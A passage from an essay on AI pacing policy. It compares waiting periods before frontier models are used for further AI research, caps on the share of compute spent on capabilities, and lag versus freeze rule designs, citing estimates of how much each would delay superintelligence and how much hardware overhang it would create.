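In November, Amodei proposed more specifically that a company be required to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. He still opposes a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits and that people can build it safely, but he does not include overhang among his reasons. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) similarly distinguishes choosing how fast AI advances from halting it only to resume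 in a worse position, which he considers a blunder.

A 90-day wait could create very little overhang. In that time, the computing power a dollar buys would grow by about 9%, and the world's stock of AI chips by about a third. For a 60-day wait, the figures are 6% and 22%. The developer's machines wouldn't sit idle, because its researchers would keep working with the previous model. After the wait, the new model would speed up their work by about as much as it would have three months earlier.

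Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model from the AI Futures Project to calculate the total delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The delay is longer than 60 days because each new generation of AI has to wait, but it is still short because the previous generation is only slightly worse. Over 126 days the stock of chips would grow by about half, so superintelligence would arrive with that much more hardware available than it would have had without the policy.

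Anthropic is experimenting with a shorter wait of 14 days and has postponed the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Gould and Bostock estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Häggström allowed for six more generations of AI before developers lost control, which gives a total delay of 84 days. Even assuming that no progress or "technological overhang" would build up during the waits, he thought this was hopelessly inadequate.

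Anthropic's postponed training run illustrates the pause argument better than its waiting period does. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that a six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). If so, the developer makes up more than 90% of the lost time, because its research continues while the training run waits. Lifland estimates that 14-day waits throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Under a rule that slows the research itself, a developer can make up much less of the lost time. Lifland's figures and Gould and Bostock's come from the same group's modelling, so their broad agreement doesn't independently confirm either.

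Stronger policies could create a larger overhang. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting the share of computing power that a company can spend on making AI more capable. The rest would go mainly to customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making AI more capable before the policy begins. If a government later removed the 15% cap overnight, the company could move its machines back to this work and increase the computing power behind it more than fourfold. Raising the cap gradually would avoid this sudden increase.

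The design of a waiting rule matters for the same reason. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) distinguishes a lag, under which developers can use a model for research only once it reaches a certain age, from a freeze, under which they can't use any model above a fixed level of ability. Under a lag, developers stay the same number of months behind their best model. Under a freeze, the gap grows for as long as they keep training better models, and ending the freeze would make all of those models available for research at once.

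Companies could also do more safety work without slowing AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that moves computing power from customers to safety research and leaves its other research unchanged. New capabilities arrive on the same dates, so no overhang builds up. In his main example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the result for the best policy he tested that also cut capabilities research. The result depends on his assumptions about how much safety research can achieve, and a 51% chance of catastrophe gives little support for continuing at full speed.
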